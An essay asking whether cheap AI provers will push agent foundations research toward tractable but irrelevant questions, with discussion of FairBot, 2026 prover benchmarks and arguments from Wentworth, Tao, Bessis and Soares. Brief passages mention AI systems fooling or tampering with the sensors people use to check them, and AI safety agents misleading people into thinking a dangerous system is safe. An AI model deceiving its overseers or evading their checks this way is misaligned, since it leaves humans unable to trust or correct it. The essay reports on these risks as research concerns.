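# Will AI provers pull agent foundations toward questions that are provable but irrelevant?

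## What agent foundations asks and what AI provers can do

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that looks for exact definitions and theorems about agents. An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring something about, so a person, a firm or a program can be one. Researchers in the field study what it takes for something to have goals and beliefs, make a decision, or trust another agent, and they hope to understand very capable AI systems before anyone builds them. The field developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

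Much of what agent foundations researchers produce is mathematics, and AI systems can now prove many of the kinds of statements that arise in mathematical research, sometimes for a few dollars each. This could help a small field with a long list of things to prove, but the worry is that researchers will drift toward versions of their questions that AI systems can settle, about tiny games and perfectly rational agents, and neglect the questions about real AI systems that they started with. Hardly anyone has written about this worry explicitly, so the argument draws on neighbouring subjects, especially mathematics. It also depends on what the field's questions look like and which part of the work an AI system does when it proves something.

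### Three questions about agents

Textbook decision theory puts the agent outside its problem. The agent has a list of actions, knows how likely each outcome is and how much each is worth, and picks the best action. A real AI system runs on a computer that is part of the world it reasons about, and it is too small to hold a complete model of that world. Its own decision is also one of the facts it has to predict. Suppose it can work out from its own code that it will turn left. It is then unclear what it means to ask what would happen if it turned right. People consider such alternatives easily, but nobody has a fully satisfactory account of how a machine should do it. Researchers call this family of problems embedded agency.

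Another question is when an agent can trust a changed version of itself. An AI system that can rewrite its own code would want some assurance that the new version will pursue the same ends. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to the obvious policy, which is to accept a successor if it acts only on what it can prove, on the principle that whatever it proves is true. The theorem says that if a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic proves "if there is a proof of φ, then φ", it also proves φ. A system that proved this statement for every φ, including 0 = 1, would therefore prove that 0 = 1, which a consistent system cannot do. So an agent cannot prove that a successor using the same rules of proof is reliable in everything it proves. It needs some weaker or cleverer kind of trust, and what that should be is a research question.

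Another question in agent foundations is what a concept is. If people ask an AI system to look after human beings, something inside the system has to represent roughly what those people mean by "human beings". Two minds that learned from different data may divide up the world differently. A system that keeps learning may also revise its picture of the world so thoroughly that its old concepts have no obvious counterparts in the new one. It would be useful to know when two minds share a concept, and when a concept survives that kind of revision.

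Jeremy Gillen explains why such questions matter in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, which announces a group at the research institute Resolution that will work on concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory. He argues that most fields of engineering can reason precisely about situations nobody has yet seen, and can base design decisions on that reasoning. For example, engineers calculate a bridge's maximum load before any lorry crosses it. AI has nothing comparable, and Gillen wants theory that would let people ask sharper questions about how a superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human) will behave after it has learned a great deal, modified itself and dealt with other agents. Waiting to see how it behaves is a poor method if people might not recover from the first serious failure.

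Gillen thinks this work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he generally puts delaying or stopping the race ahead of technical research. He also says that without curiosity as a motive, researchers easily slip away from the deep confusions they ultimately need to resolve. He was not writing about provers, but the remark bears on the worry about drift.

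### Prose proofs and machine-checked proofs

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose for other mathematicians. A prose proof leaves out steps that an expert reader can fill in, and it counts as correct once enough competent people have read it and found no flaw. This works well, but it depends on a small number of readers, who get tired.

A proof assistant is software that mechanically checks whether every step of a proof follows. The user writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in the software's own formal language. The best-known proof assistant is Lean. The correctness of a proof checked this way no longer depends on the reputation or diligence of whoever wrote it, as the mathematician Terence Tao notes in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay based on his lecture to that year's International Congress of Mathematicians. But formal proofs take more work to write.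 An argument that fills a page in prose may need many pages of Lean code, because the user has to justify steps that a prose proof would pass over with "clearly".

An AI prover is an AI system that produces proofs or refutations, in either form. Most are large language models, often run inside a harness, which is software that breaks a problem into parts, calls the model many times and checks the pieces. For example, each problem on a public leaderboard run by Lean is a formal statement with the word "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing argument, where the proof should be. The prover is given the statement and has to replace "sorry" with a proof that Lean accepts. In a copy of the leaderboard from September 2026, the top entry, Axiom Prover, had done this for 264 problems.

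Machine checking used to be so slow that people reserved it for a few famous results, but this has changed too. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes how a team translated the proof of this major theorem about three-dimensional spaces into Lean for about $25,000 in AI subscriptions and rented servers. One AI model wrote the formal statements of the milestones, then that model and a second one reviewed them over several rounds, separately from the proving. AI agents also carried out the proofs, but people directed the work and reviewed the output, and mathematicians had to clarify what the mathematics required.

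The separate review was necessary because Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement as written, but cannot check whether that statement matches what anyone meant. A checked proof also doesn't guarantee that anyone learns something. Tao describes a public database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably right, but in a substantial number of cases no expert has vouched for the proof, and some submitters have said they are not qualified to judge.

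### One question worked through

Someone worried about advanced AI might ask how an AI should act when another agent can read its code. The question could arise if two AI systems negotiating for two companies each had a copy of the other, and so knew more about how the other decides than any human negotiator could. This is the intended question, meaning the informal one a researcher wants to answer. Nobody can prove an answer to it yet, because "act", "read" and "should" don't have exact meanings.

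*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies an exact mathematical version of a question like this one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2; if both defect, each gets 1; and if only one defects, the defector gets more than 2 and the cooperator less than 1. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who reason that way get 1 each instead of 2. In the paper's version, two programs play the game once, and each receives the other's source code before it chooses.

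Earlier authors had noticed that a program could cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against all other programs. This cooperation is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an idle comment to one copy, which doesn't change what it does, makes the other defect against it. Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that could work out for themselves whom to cooperate with. The simplest of these, FairBot, searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise.

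Two FairBots provably cooperate with each other, even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. This isn't obvious in advance, because each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's, and mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. The proof relies on Löb's theorem, which gets in the way of self-trust but here helps the agents cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev proved the result first, in an unpublished draft. No opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates, provided the axioms of arithmetic prove nothing false. Barasz and colleagues went on to build PrudentBot, which cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against a program that cooperates with everybody.

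What remains is to carry the theorem back to the AI systems that prompted the question. The whole path looks like this:

| Step | In this example | What could certify it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended question | How should an AI act when another agent can read its code? | Nothing formal |
| Formal variant | A one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that search for proofs about each other | Human judgement that it captures the question |
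| Theorem | FairBot cooperates with FairBot | A proof, which a proof assistant can check |
| Reading back | What this implies for a trained system such as a language model | Argument and experiment |

A prover does its work in the row marked "Theorem". It needs only the definition of FairBot and the claim that FairBot cooperates with itself. It would not have saved much effort here, since the short version of the proof in Barasz and colleagues takes two sentences once Löb's theorem is available. The achievement was thinking of FairBot and, before that, seeing that a worry about AI systems reading each other's code might become a problem about programs that search for proofs. A language model can also propose formal variants, but it has to guess what somebody wanted to know, and no proof assistant can check that guess.

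So a question can lose relevance before the prover starts. The variant has two players who each choose once between two actions, share a payoff table, and read each other's code perfectly. Real agents might show each other false code, or only part of it. If the researcher wanted to know whether an AI system should let others read its code at all, even a flawless proof about this game would not answer that question, because the game has no move for refusing.

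Barasz and colleagues made a further substitution here, which they openly call a "bait-and-switch". Proofs about programs that stop after a limited time are untidy, so the researchers did their proofs about formulas of arithmetic instead, where all that matters is whether a finite proof exists, however long. They defend the switch by pointing out that their tools have versions for proofs of limited length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* later dealt directly with agents with bounded resources. The substitution seems to have done little harm, but separate mathematics was needed to find that out.

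A theorem can also lose its relevance after it is proved, when people apply it to real systems. A large language model's "code" is mostly billions of numbers set by training, and nobody wrote a rule there for when to cooperate. No one currently knows how to prove from those numbers that the model will cooperate with a given opponent. FairBot defects when there is no proof to find, so as far as anyone can tell, it would defect against a language model. A looser lesson is that agents able to see into each other have a way to cooperate even in a single encounter. That may well be right, but the theorem does not establish it for agents that see into each other only partially and reason by something other than formal proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) rederives the FairBot result in an appendix, but it also has to assume that the players search for proofs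 in a sound formal system. We would have to test trained systems to learn whether they behave at all similarly.

### How strong provers are in late 2026

Most public evidence about AI and mathematics is hard to interpret because, as Tao complains, people announce successes, keep quiet about failures, and often leave out the number of attempts and the cost. First Proof is an attempt by four mathematicians to provide better evidence. They collect problems that came up naturally in their colleagues' research and that the colleagues have solved, but whose solutions have never been public.

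*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten such problems, each with a known proof of at most eight pages. The systems got one attempt, at most 24 hours and no human help. About thirty specialists refereed the anonymized answers roughly as a journal would. For seven of the ten problems, at least one answer passed, meaning it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An attempt at one problem cost from $8, for some of the answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro used on its own, to $951, for one from ProofCouncil, an academic harness that makes many calls to several models.

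According to the referees' comments, no system made substantial progress on one problem in metric geometry. The systems did best on problems that resembled something already in the literature. Three of them solved another geometry problem by adapting a proof from the contributor's own earlier paper, in some cases keeping even its labels. The systems tended to write out routine steps in meticulous detail and skim over the hard ones. But one system solved a problem about random differential equations by a new method that impressed the referees.

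None of the ten problems came from agent foundations. The closest in subject is probably the one in computability theory, the branch of logic that studies what programs can and cannot do. Three of the four systems passed that problem, and the fourth tried to prove the wrong answer.

The third batch came out on 14 October 2026, with ten new problems, proofs of up to twelve pages, and a penalty for wrong answers. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil got nine right and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used directly, got seven; each problem was solved by at least one system. Astra's entire run cost $36, while ProofCouncil's cost $1,888. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, reports that of the other three entrants, an academic harness named MerLean solved four, Anthropic's Siege three, and Humanize none. Siege submitted nothing on five of the problems, according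 to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), so its score partly reflects caution. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) notes that Humanize was the only entrant built on a model anyone can download. This matters for researchers who cannot or will not depend on the large AI companies.

*From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the June batch (seven out of ten) with the October batch (ten out of ten), since both the problems and the scoring changed, so the two results don't establish a growth curve. The fall in price perhaps matters more, because it determines whether a researcher will try a prover on a passing thought or save it for something important. The provers' writing and scholarship still lag behind their correctness. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions, and First Proof calls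 the exposition "generally weak".

All of those problems had a short proof that somebody already knew, which makes them easier as a class than open problems. There are also results on open problems, but they are less certain. In August, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on ten results from Astra whose proofs had been checked in Lean but not yet peer reviewed. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the Erdős database, called them "big news". He does not give such praise easily. When an OpenAI executive claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, Bloom pointed out that the model had found existing papers that Bloom had not known about. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* noted that a large OpenAI release on 6 October 2026 included claimed proofs of two versions of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how much room one needs to turn a needle in every direction.

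First Proof does not measure the part of research that comes before the proof, as Abouzaid and colleagues acknowledge. They hold that finding good conjectures, definitions and frameworks is at least as important as proving things, and they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI systems can do it. One of their problems illustrates the importance of definitions. Sucharit Sarkar, who contributed it, wrote that its novelty lay in the definition of a certain geometric object, whose properties are fairly easy to deduce once one understands what the definition represents.

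### What the researchers say about their own use

Reports from within agent foundations are much more modest than the First Proof scores. In an online discussion in 2026, one researcher said that when he and his colleague are working, the colleague tries to give a language model some task at least once a day on average. He said the models work best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding known facts that bear on the problem. Occasionally a model combines a few such facts to complete a conceptually simple but technically dense proof. The models have also become very helpful with programming. For anything novel, though, he found them almost always useless, producing relevant-sounding words with no coherent meaning.

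This is one pair's experience, mostly with models older than those in the October tests. Later in the discussion, someone asked whether two newer models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, were any different. The reply was that they were clearly better at what earlier models already did fairly well, but that testing was still going on and it was too early to tell.

This is consistent with the benchmark. A prover receives each First Proof problem as a finished statement, after a referee has checked the human solution for clarity and correctness. Someone trying to define a concept, or to say what it would mean to trust a successor, may work for months without a finished statement to give a prover. That could explain the complaint about novel work, but a simpler explanation is that the older models were not good enough, and the discussion does not separate the two. Gillen, whose team joined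 Resolution partly to speed up its research with AI, says it is not clear to him how much AI will help.

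## The case that cheap proofs will pull research the wrong way

Provers make only one step of research much easier, the proof. If researchers choose questions partly by how soon they can expect an answer, this should draw them toward questions that need a lot of proving and little defining. The argument that this will do harm starts from a complaint about AI safety research that didn't involve provers and was mostly about other researchers.

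### Searching under the streetlight

The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where it is easy to look instead of where the answer is likely to be. The name comes from an old joke about a man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) claims that most people in AI safety have this habit, and work on easy problems when they should work on the ones that humanity's survival may depend on. He mostly takes this as given and refers doubters to other essays. His own essay is mostly about how it could have come about.

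Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months on a problem. Alice picks eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when it could fool the people checking it. She comes to understand why this is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to other work. Bob picks debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying. This doesn't require anyone to be lazy or dishonest. Funders can easily see that Bob is making progress on something, but they can hardly measure whether it helps humanity survive, and eventually most of the field is people like Bob. Wentworth notes that selection would work this way whether or not the easy problems were the right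 ones.

Selection doesn't explain why individuals turn to easy problems in the first place. Wentworth suggests that they flinch from hard ones. In his example, Carol also studies latent knowledge. She notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, and briefly wonders whether anyone could do without trustworthy sensors. She sees no way to begin, and within seconds she returns to something easier. Afterward, she may add an assumption that makes the problem manageable and claim that it would be impossible otherwise, or she may say that the easier version is at least some progress. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she just doesn't consider the matter, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

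Theorists were not his main target. He praises the crowd at ILIAD, a theory conference, where most people could see ways to attack the hard problems and so did not seem in danger of flinching. He doesn't discuss provers either, so applying his argument to theorists who use them is an extension, and a slightly unfriendly one. But selection only requires that one kind of work yields visible results much faster than another, and provers widen that gap. Bob can now prove a dozen theorems in the time one used to take him, while Alice still has nothing to show.

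Provers might also make flinching more tempting. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether AI systems should let each other read their code, and finds it easier to assume that they already read it perfectly. With a prover she may have a theorem about the simplified problem by evening, instead of facing weeks of work in which she might wonder whether it was worth the trouble. This is a guess about psychology, but so are Wentworth's own claims, since he made up his characters and offers no data. One later reviewer of his essay disputed some of its facts and called much of the supposed streetlighting a correct preference for tractable problems. Another found the account of flinching insightful.

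### When theorems stop standing in for understanding

Theorists have had some protection against this because proofs used to be hard to get. Proving a hard theorem about agents usually required understanding agents better first, so rewarding theorems indirectly rewarded understanding.

In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), David Bessis describes the same arrangement in pure mathematics, which he left to found a machine-learning company. Mathematicians gave the best jobs to people who proved the hardest theorems and no credit for definitions, although the value lay largely in the concepts. This did little harm, because proving theorems and building concepts "almost always walked hand in hand". Bessis made his name by proving a well-known conjecture about a family of symmetry groups. He thinks his better work was a definition in another paper, which he never submitted to a journal. That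 definition supplied the key ingredient of the proof.

Solving a big conjecture was therefore good evidence of a real idea, since people could hardly do it without one. Bessis argues that AI breaks this connection. He cites the mathematician Daniel Litt, who observed that in the first batch of First Proof problems, human authors often developed useful new objects and terminology while writing a solution, whereas the models usually did without them. A proof like the models' can be correct and still leave mathematicians with nothing to reuse.

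Tao makes a more general argument. Mathematicians want to solve problems, build theories, understand the world and train their successors, and progress toward one of these goals used to bring progress toward the others. Someone working on a hard problem would find a new technique, other people would take it up and teach it to students, and the resulting theory would turn out to be useful elsewhere. So mathematicians could pursue one or two goals and leave the rest unstated. Tao expects progress on one goal to stop helping the others under heavy optimization, because of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

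He gives two reasons why AI is especially likely to have this effect. The first is that generative AI is geared toward producing answers that look satisfactory, which makes it unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and what people wanted to measure. The second is that AI companies have financial reasons to pursue achievements they can announce and benchmark.

Tao divides problem solving into five stages. If mathematicians only try to solve as many open problems as possible, they get many wrong solutions, so they also have to verify them. Even then, nobody may understand the correct proofs, so someone has to explain them clearly. Other mathematicians then have to absorb each result and use it in their own work. Finally, someone has to restate it in its natural generality, find the right proof, and put it in the textbooks. Only the first stage has been an explicit goal. Tao considers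 the last the most valuable and the one AI can do least to speed up. He therefore expects proofs to accumulate faster than mathematicians can take them through the later stages, in a profession whose journals, prizes and hiring rules are all based on proofs being scarce. He asks readers to assume, but doesn't argue, that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research mathematics at a reasonable cost.

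A proof that AI produces easily can take the reward out of more valuable work, as in an episode Bessis recounts. The community around Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, had a multiyear project to formalize Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres. The company Math Inc used AI to finish first, with about 200,000 lines of code that nobody had audited and that other users could not easily build on. Mathlib still needed a clean, reusable version, but Math Inc had taken the credit for being first, and Bessis sees no social reward left for cleaning up afterwards. Patrick Massot, an expert in formalized mathematics, advised young people to choose less shiny projects that AI companies are less likely to destroy. This is a single angry dispute as told by Bessis, who sympathizes with one side but grants that proofs of this kind may still be worth something.

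The concern about irrelevant proofs is in some ways stronger for agent foundations than for mathematics, and in one way weaker. A theorem about a strange geometric object can be worth having for its own sake, but a theorem about an idealized agent, one assumed to be perfectly rational or able to compute without limit, is supposed to help people understand AI systems that will actually be built. A correct theorem can therefore fail to serve its purpose more easily in agent foundations, and the field has far fewer people to digest its results. However, AI companies are unlikely to impress investors by settling a question about FairBot, so the commercial half of Tao's argument is much weaker here.

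Tao's warning that AI can write proofs too slickly may matter more in agent foundations than in mathematics. Readers of a human proof can tell where the difficulty lay from an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. Readers of a theorem about agents particularly want to know which assumption the result depends on most, because that assumption may fail for a real system. It is harder to find when the proof presents every step as equally easy.

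### Choosing a problem is harder to check than solving it

Drift matters more if researchers can't easily detect it, and there is some reason to think they can't. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) divides research tasks into crisp and fuzzy ones. In a crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer. In a fuzzy task, such as judging what a paper implies, a good answer is harder to specify and reasonable experts may disagree.

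Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Few people could define exactly what a bus looks like in a photograph, but they recognize one when they see it. Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when human judgement is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues think this is true of steering a body of research, which involves deciding which directions are worth pursuing and whether the work as a whole covers enough ground.

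They make that point in a footnote. Their main concern is that AI agents doing safety research could lead people to believe that a dangerous system is safe, and they have mostly experimental work in mind. Still, the distinction fits provers well. A prover speeds up a crisp task and shows clearly when it has succeeded, but it doesn't show whether the task was worth doing, which people judge badly.

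Other sciences recover from bad judgement by testing their ideas. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research cannot count on this kind of correction, because a mistake may become apparent only after someone has deployed a dangerous system. A theorist may spend five years proving correct theorems about the wrong formal variant without ever seeing an experiment fail.

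Language models could make this worse when researchers ask them what to prove. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI trained on human approval will tend to keep making the errors that people don't notice, and that AI systems with the same training will tend to make the same errors. If this also holds for formal variants, the models' suggestions will look more relevant than they are, and many researchers will get similar ones. Nobody has shown this for agent foundations, but models have already produced many suggestions. In a 2026 online discussion, *mathematicians are feeling the doom*, one participant announced a public collection of mathematical problems in AI safety, for which Claude and GPT had generated more than a hundred pages of open problems in eight research agendas. Its founder calls it very much a work in progress. The problems may well be good, but somebody has to find out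 which ones are, which is another fuzzy task.

### How cheap proofs change the price of a question

A small calculation shows how strong the pull could be. The numbers are made up, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose a researcher can choose between two questions about agents that read each other's code. The clean question is whether a certain result about cooperation between two programs extends to three. She needs 20 hours for the definitions and 200 for the proof. The messy question is whether an AI system should let others read its code. She needs 300 hours to find a useful definition and 100 for the proof. Now suppose proving becomes 20 times faster, while defining takes as long as before.

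| | Clean question | Messy question | Messy relative to clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to define | 20 | 300 | 15 times |
| Hours to prove, before | 200 | 100 | half |
| Total before | 220 | 400 | 1.8 times |
| Total after | 30 | 305 | about 10 times |

Suppose also that an answer to the messy question is worth five times as much as an answer to the clean one. Before the change, the messy question took only 1.8 times as long, so it gave 2.75 times the value per hour and was clearly the better choice. Afterwards it takes about ten times as long and gives only half the value per hour. The messy question now takes 95 hours less than it did, but it has become the worse choice because the time needed for the clean question fell by a much larger proportion.

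Provers don't have to be very good for this to happen. The two questions offer equal value for the effort once proving takes 4.5 times less work. After that, further improvements matter less and less, because most of the remaining work is in defining. Even if proofs took no work, the messy question would take 15 times as much work as the clean one, so it would stay the better choice however good provers became only if it were worth more than 15 times as much.

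The calculation assumes that AI speeds up the proofs but not the defining. To make the messy question competitive again, AI would have to cut the time needed to define it from 300 hours to 145 without speeding up the clean one. Whether provers are equally good at both proofs matters much less, because even if the messy proof took no time, the messy question would still take ten times as long as the clean one.

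None of this makes the switch a mistake. The researcher can now answer 133 clean questions or 13 messy ones in 4,000 hours. If a clean answer is worth 1 and a messy one 5, the clean answers are worth 133 in total and the messy ones 65, so she would be wrong to stick to messy questions on principle. The switch is a mistake only if further clean results soon add little, or if she gets credit that doesn't depend on relevance.

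Further results about a toy problem may soon add little. Suppose each clean result is worth 5 percent less than the one before, because they are all variations on the same small game. The fifteenth then offers less value per hour than the messy question, so the researcher should prove fourteen, which takes 420 hours, or about ten weeks of full-time work, and then return to the messy question. That drift would be good for the field. It does harm only if she doesn't notice that the results are getting less interesting, or notices but has reasons to continue.

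Credit could be such a reason. If employers and funders count every theorem equally, whatever its subject, then the messy question was always bad for her career, because it gave her one result in 400 hours when she could have had one in 220. A stubborn person can accept producing a little over half as much as her colleagues. After the change she produces about a tenth as much, and the selection that Wentworth describes could easily push her out.

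Each result also creates work for other people, which is what Tao worries about. Suppose the rest of the field takes 40 hours to check each result, clean or messy, understand it and connect it with what is already known. The clean question then takes 70 hours in total and the messy one 345, slightly less than five times as many, so the messy question is again narrowly the better choice for the field as a whole. But the author doesn't spend those 40 hours herself, so for her the messy question still takes ten times as long.

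### Problems that are hard to hand over

One remedy would be to state the important questions precisely and have provers work on those. MIRI tried something similar with people. One participant in *mathematicians are feeling the doom* recalls that, around 2012 to 2014, MIRI presented AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want, as more of a mathematics problem than a programming problem, and tried to separate out parts that would appeal to mathematicians.

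Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher who spent about a decade on the problem, replied that it is more philosophical and conceptual than mathematical. He doesn't think it is feasible to direct people to the parts that matter. He says the work requires people to keep large questions open for years, revise their basic concepts as they go, and keep looking beyond the places that are easiest to search. He thinks few people seem inclined to do this and offers several possible explanations, including that he is deluded.

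He had given newcomers similar advice a year earlier, posting as tsvibt, in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with the broad abilities of a human mind). He told them that there is no list of the real problems, and that people who only talk about "nice, empirical, mathematical things" will end up searching where it is easiest to look. He added that the most important problems tend to be illegible, meaning that other people have trouble seeing what the problem is or why it matters, so they attract less funding and fewer jobs and collaborators. If he is right, 300 hours is far too low a figure for defining a messy question, and a prover hardly helps with the questions that matter most.

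Another participant in the 2026 discussion illustrates why the problems are so hard to define with the question of what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. An agent may have to ask this when it considers turning right although its code makes it turn left. No such situation exists to study, so researchers have to make philosophical progress on what properties a sensible answer should have before they have anything to prove. The participant doesn't think this makes progress impossible, but researchers have to find formal versions of the question that are tractable and keep some relevance to AI.

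Benson-Tilsen's view is difficult to test. He says he offers his advice without evidence or justification, and if nobody can point to the important problems, it is hard to show that a particular theorem has missed them. He is also friendlier to mathematics than his remark about the streetlight suggests. In a comment under his advice, he compares solving alignment to reaching the moon with the technology of Ancient Greece. Most agent foundations, he says, would be like "mathematicians screwing around", which is healthy and eventually produces the calculus that rocket engineers need, but takes a very long time. If so, faster proofs might shorten the wait, but not if they kept everyone busy proving more theorems on familiar topics.

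Researchers can also go wrong by being too slow to formalize anything. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) warned some theorists against settling on makeshift formal definitions too early, and others against staying abstract and never reaching a definition. Provers reward premature definitions, but they might help the second group by giving them a reason to write something down. It isn't always clear who is making which mistake. *The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis* (2023) points out that work that seems too abstract to one researcher can seem too concrete to another, depending on how they expect AI to become dangerous.

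Gillen's safeguard against drifting away from the deep confusions is curiosity, which partly answers the worry about credit. Someone who wants to understand trust for its own sake will probably notice when a theorem about trust leaves her as confused as before, even if it helps her career. But people can be curious about small puzzles too, and a prover offers an endless supply of those with answers. Gillen's team starts with five researchers, few enough to judge each other's work by reading it instead of counting theorems. Later it plans to hire interns and junior researchers, who will need something to show their next employer.

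## The case for proving what can be proved about idealized agents

Agent foundations researchers studied idealized agents long before AI provers made it convenient. They argued that simplifying a problem exposes confusion. If nobody can say how to solve it even with unlimited computing power, the field is missing an idea, and a faster computer won't help. A theorem about an agent that could never exist may be the quickest way to find an idea that real systems need.

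The best-known statement of this argument is *MIRI's Approach*, a post by Nate Soares on MIRI's blog (MIRI 2015). Another is *Unbounded analysis*, a page on Arbital, a reference site where MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and others explained alignment theory. An "unbounded" program would need an impossible amount of computing power to run.

### What unlimited computing power would not solve

Both works use chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, and correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside. But he also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, whereas a chess player can always choose a different move. Poe didn't know what a machine would have to compute to play chess, so a more powerful machine would not have helped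 him. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfect chess by searching every legal continuation to the end of the game. Shannon understood what kind of work a chess program has to do, even though no computer could finish that search and it took until 1997 for a practical program, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion.

Soares uses the example to separate problems that people could solve with enough computing power from those they still couldn't. He puts computer vision in the first group. Given an indestructible box that shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers, a program could test every possible explanation of the box's behaviour, up to some size, and would eventually answer very well. The program would be hopelessly slow, but people know how to write it.

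Agent foundations researchers don't know how to write a program that makes as much diamond as possible. Soares allows the programmer a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to robotic factories, and defines diamond exactly, as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Brute force can find programs that predict what the computer's sensors will report. But the computer receives no score for diamond, so it has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep finding them after it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. The problem raises the question of what a concept is, without the difficulties of human values.

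Soares proposed working only on problems of this kind that met three criteria. They had to be tractable, meaning people could already do productive mathematics on them, and ordinary AI research had to be unlikely to solve them anyway. They also had to be critical, meaning people could not safely leave them to a machine without solving them first.

Soares was writing long before AI provers existed, and they affect these criteria in opposite ways. They make far more problems tractable, but they also make the proving itself less critical, because people can safely leave it to a machine if a proof assistant can check the proof. Choosing the definitions and judging whether they fit are still critical. The 2015 argument is therefore a good defence of studying idealized agents, but it gives no reason to prefer a question because a prover can answer it.

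### Two objections from 2015

Unlimited computing power may be a misleading assumption. In the comments on *MIRI's Approach*, Kaj Sotala suggested that the diamond problem might partly be a product of it. An agent with infinite computing power can replace everything it believes with a single model of the smallest particles, but it then has to find carbon in that model. An agent with limited resources would keep several models at different levels of detail and switch between them as needed. It would build the detailed models to serve goals it had already described in coarser terms. The problem would be to keep the models properly connected, and Sotala expected AI developers to solve that anyway, because no general AI could work otherwise.

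Another commenter, Jacob Cannell, thought that AI was becoming a field of approximations, like computer graphics, where people try techniques, keep what works and rarely prove anything. Soares replied that the builders of 1970s expert systems, which reasoned from long lists of hand-written rules, could have said the same. Judea Pearl and others then developed a theory of probabilistic reasoning that replaced a whole class of improvised methods. Cannell answered that this theory had displaced expert systems in only a few areas, and that neural networks were finally displacing them in most of the others.

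Soares also imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AI system builds its model of the world. He expected an explanation of the algorithm, and wondered whether Cannell expected the programmer to say "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". Eleven years later, the second answer fairly describes how people build AI systems.

This doesn't refute Soares's main claim that people who build AI this way can't be confident about what they have built. In a later post, he still thought that people had "basically no idea" how to make an advanced AI system pursue even a goal as simple as diamond. But he had also hoped to find theory that would be useful however people came to build AI, and they went ahead without it. He and Yudkowsky have since become much more pessimistic. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy update quotes a footnote according to which both men think humanity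 should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and should first find ways to make people smarter. This judgement is about the difficulty of the problem and doesn't show that simplifying it was a mistake, though it does mean that the method's best-known advocates no longer expect it to be enough.

### How simplification goes wrong

*Unbounded analysis* acknowledges that results about unrealistic agents may not hold for realistic ones. It also acknowledges that nobody can run the programs, so some mistakes that a crash would expose can go unnoticed for years.

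The page recommends asking whether one could write the code, as a substitute for running it. In its example, a philosopher's theory of chess has a symbol for the ideal goodness of a move, and the paper looks precise. A programmer who tries to implement the theory can write the parts that draw the board and accept moves, but finds nothing to write for the part that calculates goodness. The philosopher could have discovered this much sooner by working out at a whiteboard how to write the program.

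A researcher can also simplify away the very thing that was confusing. Suppose she wants to know how an agent could trust a successor, and assumes that it can simulate the successor exactly and see everything it will ever do. This removes the problem, but only by making the agent larger than its successor, and she wanted to understand agents that improve themselves. *Unbounded analysis* turns this objection into a new requirement that the agent be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what it will do. Even an agent that can search through all possible proofs has difficulty meeting this requirement, partly because of Löb's theorem. *Unbounded analysis* acknowledges that the difficulty might come only from using logic instead of probabilities, but anyone who thinks so then has the fairly precise task of showing how probabilities would solve it.

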